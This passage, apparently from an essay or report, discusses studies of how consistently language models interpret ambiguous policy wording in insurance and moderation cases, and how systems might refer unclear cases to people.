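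People also settle contested terms without noticing, as the experiments on readers show. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models make this worse because one system answers so many questions, users tend to treat its reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. These arguments are about consequences and don't show that a model misses more hard cases than a school librarian or a busy adjuster would.

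### Inconsistent answers as a warning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that treats inconsistent verdicts as the sign of a borderline case. The model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy.

Referring every case in which a model's verdict changes with the wording could produce many false alarms. Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 insurance stories, using nine wordings. A model reached the same conclusion under all nine in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story, and GPT-4 accounted for 5 of those 9. An insurer using GPT-4 this way would have referred 133 of the 138 stories. Only 46 were written to be unclear, so at least 87 of the referrals would have been false alarms.

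Ignoring a single stray answer reduces the number of stories to refer to 70, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings for the other 68. At least 24 of those 70 would still be stories written to be clear. Much of the inconsistency came from confusing wordings, not from the policies. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that a person was *not* covered. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the verdicts were unanimous for only a third of the items.

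A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer regardless of the story. On the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 92 percent of the stories, and three gave it to all of them. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to a stopped clock. A panel that included one would show disagreement whenever the other members reached the opposite verdict.

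GPT-4 matched people's answers most closely. With the plainest wording, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the share of people who would pay. With the most favorable cut-off, that gap predicted the majority's answer for 83 percent of the stories, compared with 61 percent for always predicting "covered". But GPT-4 could strongly favor an answer that most people rejected. In one story, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 points higher than "not covered", but only 17 percent of people thought she was covered.

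Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5, a newer model that is also no longer current. With reasoning switched on, its answers stayed fairly stable when the question was reworded, but they still didn't match people's answers well. Greater stability makes a model more useful for deciding claims, but it may make it less useful for spotting hard ones, because if the model reads "from" the same way every time, rewording the question will never reveal the other reading.

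He and colleagues asked the models only for verdicts, as did Purushothama and colleagues. Neither group asked which cases were contested, so their results show how far one can infer that a rule is unclear from inconsistent decisions. A model that gives a one-sided verdict on the trampoline might still correctly answer whether contractors and insurers would disagree about it.

### What should trigger a referral

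Handschuh and colleagues advise designers to use the result of the executable rules, never a model's own confidence, to determine which cases the model passes on. In their example, a university has three applicants' files. The rules decide two, and the third goes to an admissions officer because the rules reach no decision on it. A model reads that file and adds a note with its opinion, which isn't binding. If the model fails to respond, the officer learns of the failure, and the system doesn't treat it as agreement.

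The advice is well founded. Most readers of the sand story were confident even though they were almost evenly divided, and GPT-4 strongly favored an answer about the paint that few people shared. Purushothama and colleagues warn that the probabilities a model assigns to its words describe what it is likely to write and shouldn't be taken as estimates of how likely it is to be right.

Executable rules can't flag the wave claim as unclear once a programmer has chosen a reading of "from". For judgments that depend on wording, Handschuh and colleagues suggest using several readers and treating any disagreement between them as "unclear". They also cite evidence that one strong model, asked to compare two answers, gave the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time when the answers were swapped. They recommend asking in both orders and requiring the verdicts to match.

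They give no measurements for this way of dividing the work, but they do report some for a related design, in which the stricter of two verdicts wins. Teams at a programming contest in October 2026 built systems of this kind. One system had to hold back invoices that a company must not pay. On a test with 600 such invoices, a small open model alone paid 337, ordinary program checks alone paid 174, and the combination paid 29. If the model and the checks had erred independently, about

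600 × (337/600) × (174/600) ≈ 98

invoices should have slipped past both. The lower figure suggests that they tended to fail on different invoices, which is what makes a second reader worth having. The cost was more false alarms. On a smaller test, the combination held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, and the model alone held up 2.

Each of those invoices had a right answer, so the contest shows how to catch errors but not how to recognize hard cases. The only number Handschuh and colleagues accept as a gate, a model's measured precision on a particular task, has the same problem. Precision is the share of a model's verdicts that are right, and an insurer can measure it only on clear claims. To test the gate on hard ones, the insurer could have a panel of careful readers vote on a sample of past claims, then take the claims that split the panel and count how many the gate would have referred.
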